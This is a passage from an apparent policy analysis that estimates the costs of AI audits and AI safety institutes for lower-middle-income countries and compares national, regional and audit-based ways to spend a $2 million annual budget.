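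Audit prices are rarely public, so this estimate relies on assumptions. Suppose an audit takes one person-year of work (four people for three months) at $60,000. Local experts, legal advice and travel might add $20,000, for a total of $80,000. If funders set aside 2 per cent of their AI spending, they would have $7 million to $12 million a year, enough for roughly 90 to 150 audits. But an audit would take up half the budget of a project like the $160,000 one that the Inter-American Development Bank approved for Robot Laura's developer. Projects that small would need something lighter, such as the short assessments that Eticas did in Africa and Asia.

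The conditions wouldn't reach systems that governments or companies buy with their own money. Buenos Aires licensed facial recognition without development bank funding, and a private clinic in Asunción could put a chatbot on its website without it too. Some outside help also doesn't pay for scrutiny. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants and credits for Anthropic's models in health and education. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but warn that many services may come to depend on one company's model and on tests designed by that company. They recommend independent evaluation and test materials that work with any model.

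### How one country could spend $2 million a year

A hypothetical lower-middle-income country has $2 million a year for AI assurance, about the same as India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. It could open a national institute, join nine neighbours in a regional one, or audit the riskiest systems its government uses. The budgets in this table are assumptions, as is the cost of $60,000 per specialist, which is less than a third of the top specialist salary at Britain's institute (about $193,000).

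| Choice | Assumed spending | What it buys each year |
|---|---|---|
| National institute | $900,000 on specialists, $500,000 on computing and model access, $400,000 on management and premises, $200,000 on translators and reviewers | A team of 15 specialists |
| Regional institute | $2 million from each of ten countries | A tenth of a $20 million institute |
| Audits | $400,000 on an office that chooses systems and publishes reports, $1.6 million on audits | 20 audits at $80,000 each |

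The national institute could do useful tests of models already on sale. Stanford's HELM comparison of 30 models cost $38,001 in access fees and used 19,500 hours of GPU time, which would add $58,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. The institute's computing budget would therefore cover about five exercises of that size a year at 2022 access prices, and more at today's. Long tests of hacking agents could use up the budget much faster. The institute would also have little chance of getting early access to closed models. It might struggle to keep its staff, and could afford only seven people if it had to double their pay to stop them moving abroad.

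A regional institute with $20 million would have twice the American centre's yearly grant from Congress, but less than a quarter of the British institute's budget. How much its members gained would depend on how much of their work overlapped. Suppose testing a model costs $200,000, of which $150,000 is for work that is the same everywhere and $50,000 is for work on local languages and laws. Ten national institutes would spend $2 million testing it separately. A regional institute would do the common work once and the local work ten times, for $650,000. If the common work cost only $20,000 and the local work $180,000, the regional institute would spend $1.82 million, saving 9 per cent.

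Pooling therefore suits tests of general abilities and safeguards much better than tests of local systems. It also takes time to arrange, and the ASEAN network's slow start suggests that a government should not count on a regional institute's results in the first year or two. If three of the ten members stopped paying, the budget would fall to $14 million.

The government could start audits sooner, since it already has authority over the systems its own departments run. It could require access and publication in its contracts with suppliers. Twenty audits in a year would be more than Galdon Clavell and Magaard found in a decade across most of the developing world. But the number depends heavily on price. If only foreign firms could do the work, at $200,000 an audit, the country would get eight. The government could require those firms to work with a local university, so that some of the skill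 stayed in the country. It would also need money to fix the faults, which could cost far more than finding them.

For most countries in this position, audits are probably the best first use of the money. Foreign testers may find a flaw that affects every user of a model, but they are unlikely to examine another country's welfare score or hospital alarm. The case for audits is weaker if those testers stop publishing their findings, as the American centre has done. As a precaution, the country could put $500,000 into a regional institute and still pay for 13 audits. If nine neighbours did the same, the institute would have $5 million a year.

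A national institute makes more sense for a large country with its own armed forces to advise and many languages to test, but it would need more than $2 million. A government that uses only three or four important AI systems could audit them all within months. It should then put most of its money into a regional institute and keep enough to repeat the audits when suppliers change their products.
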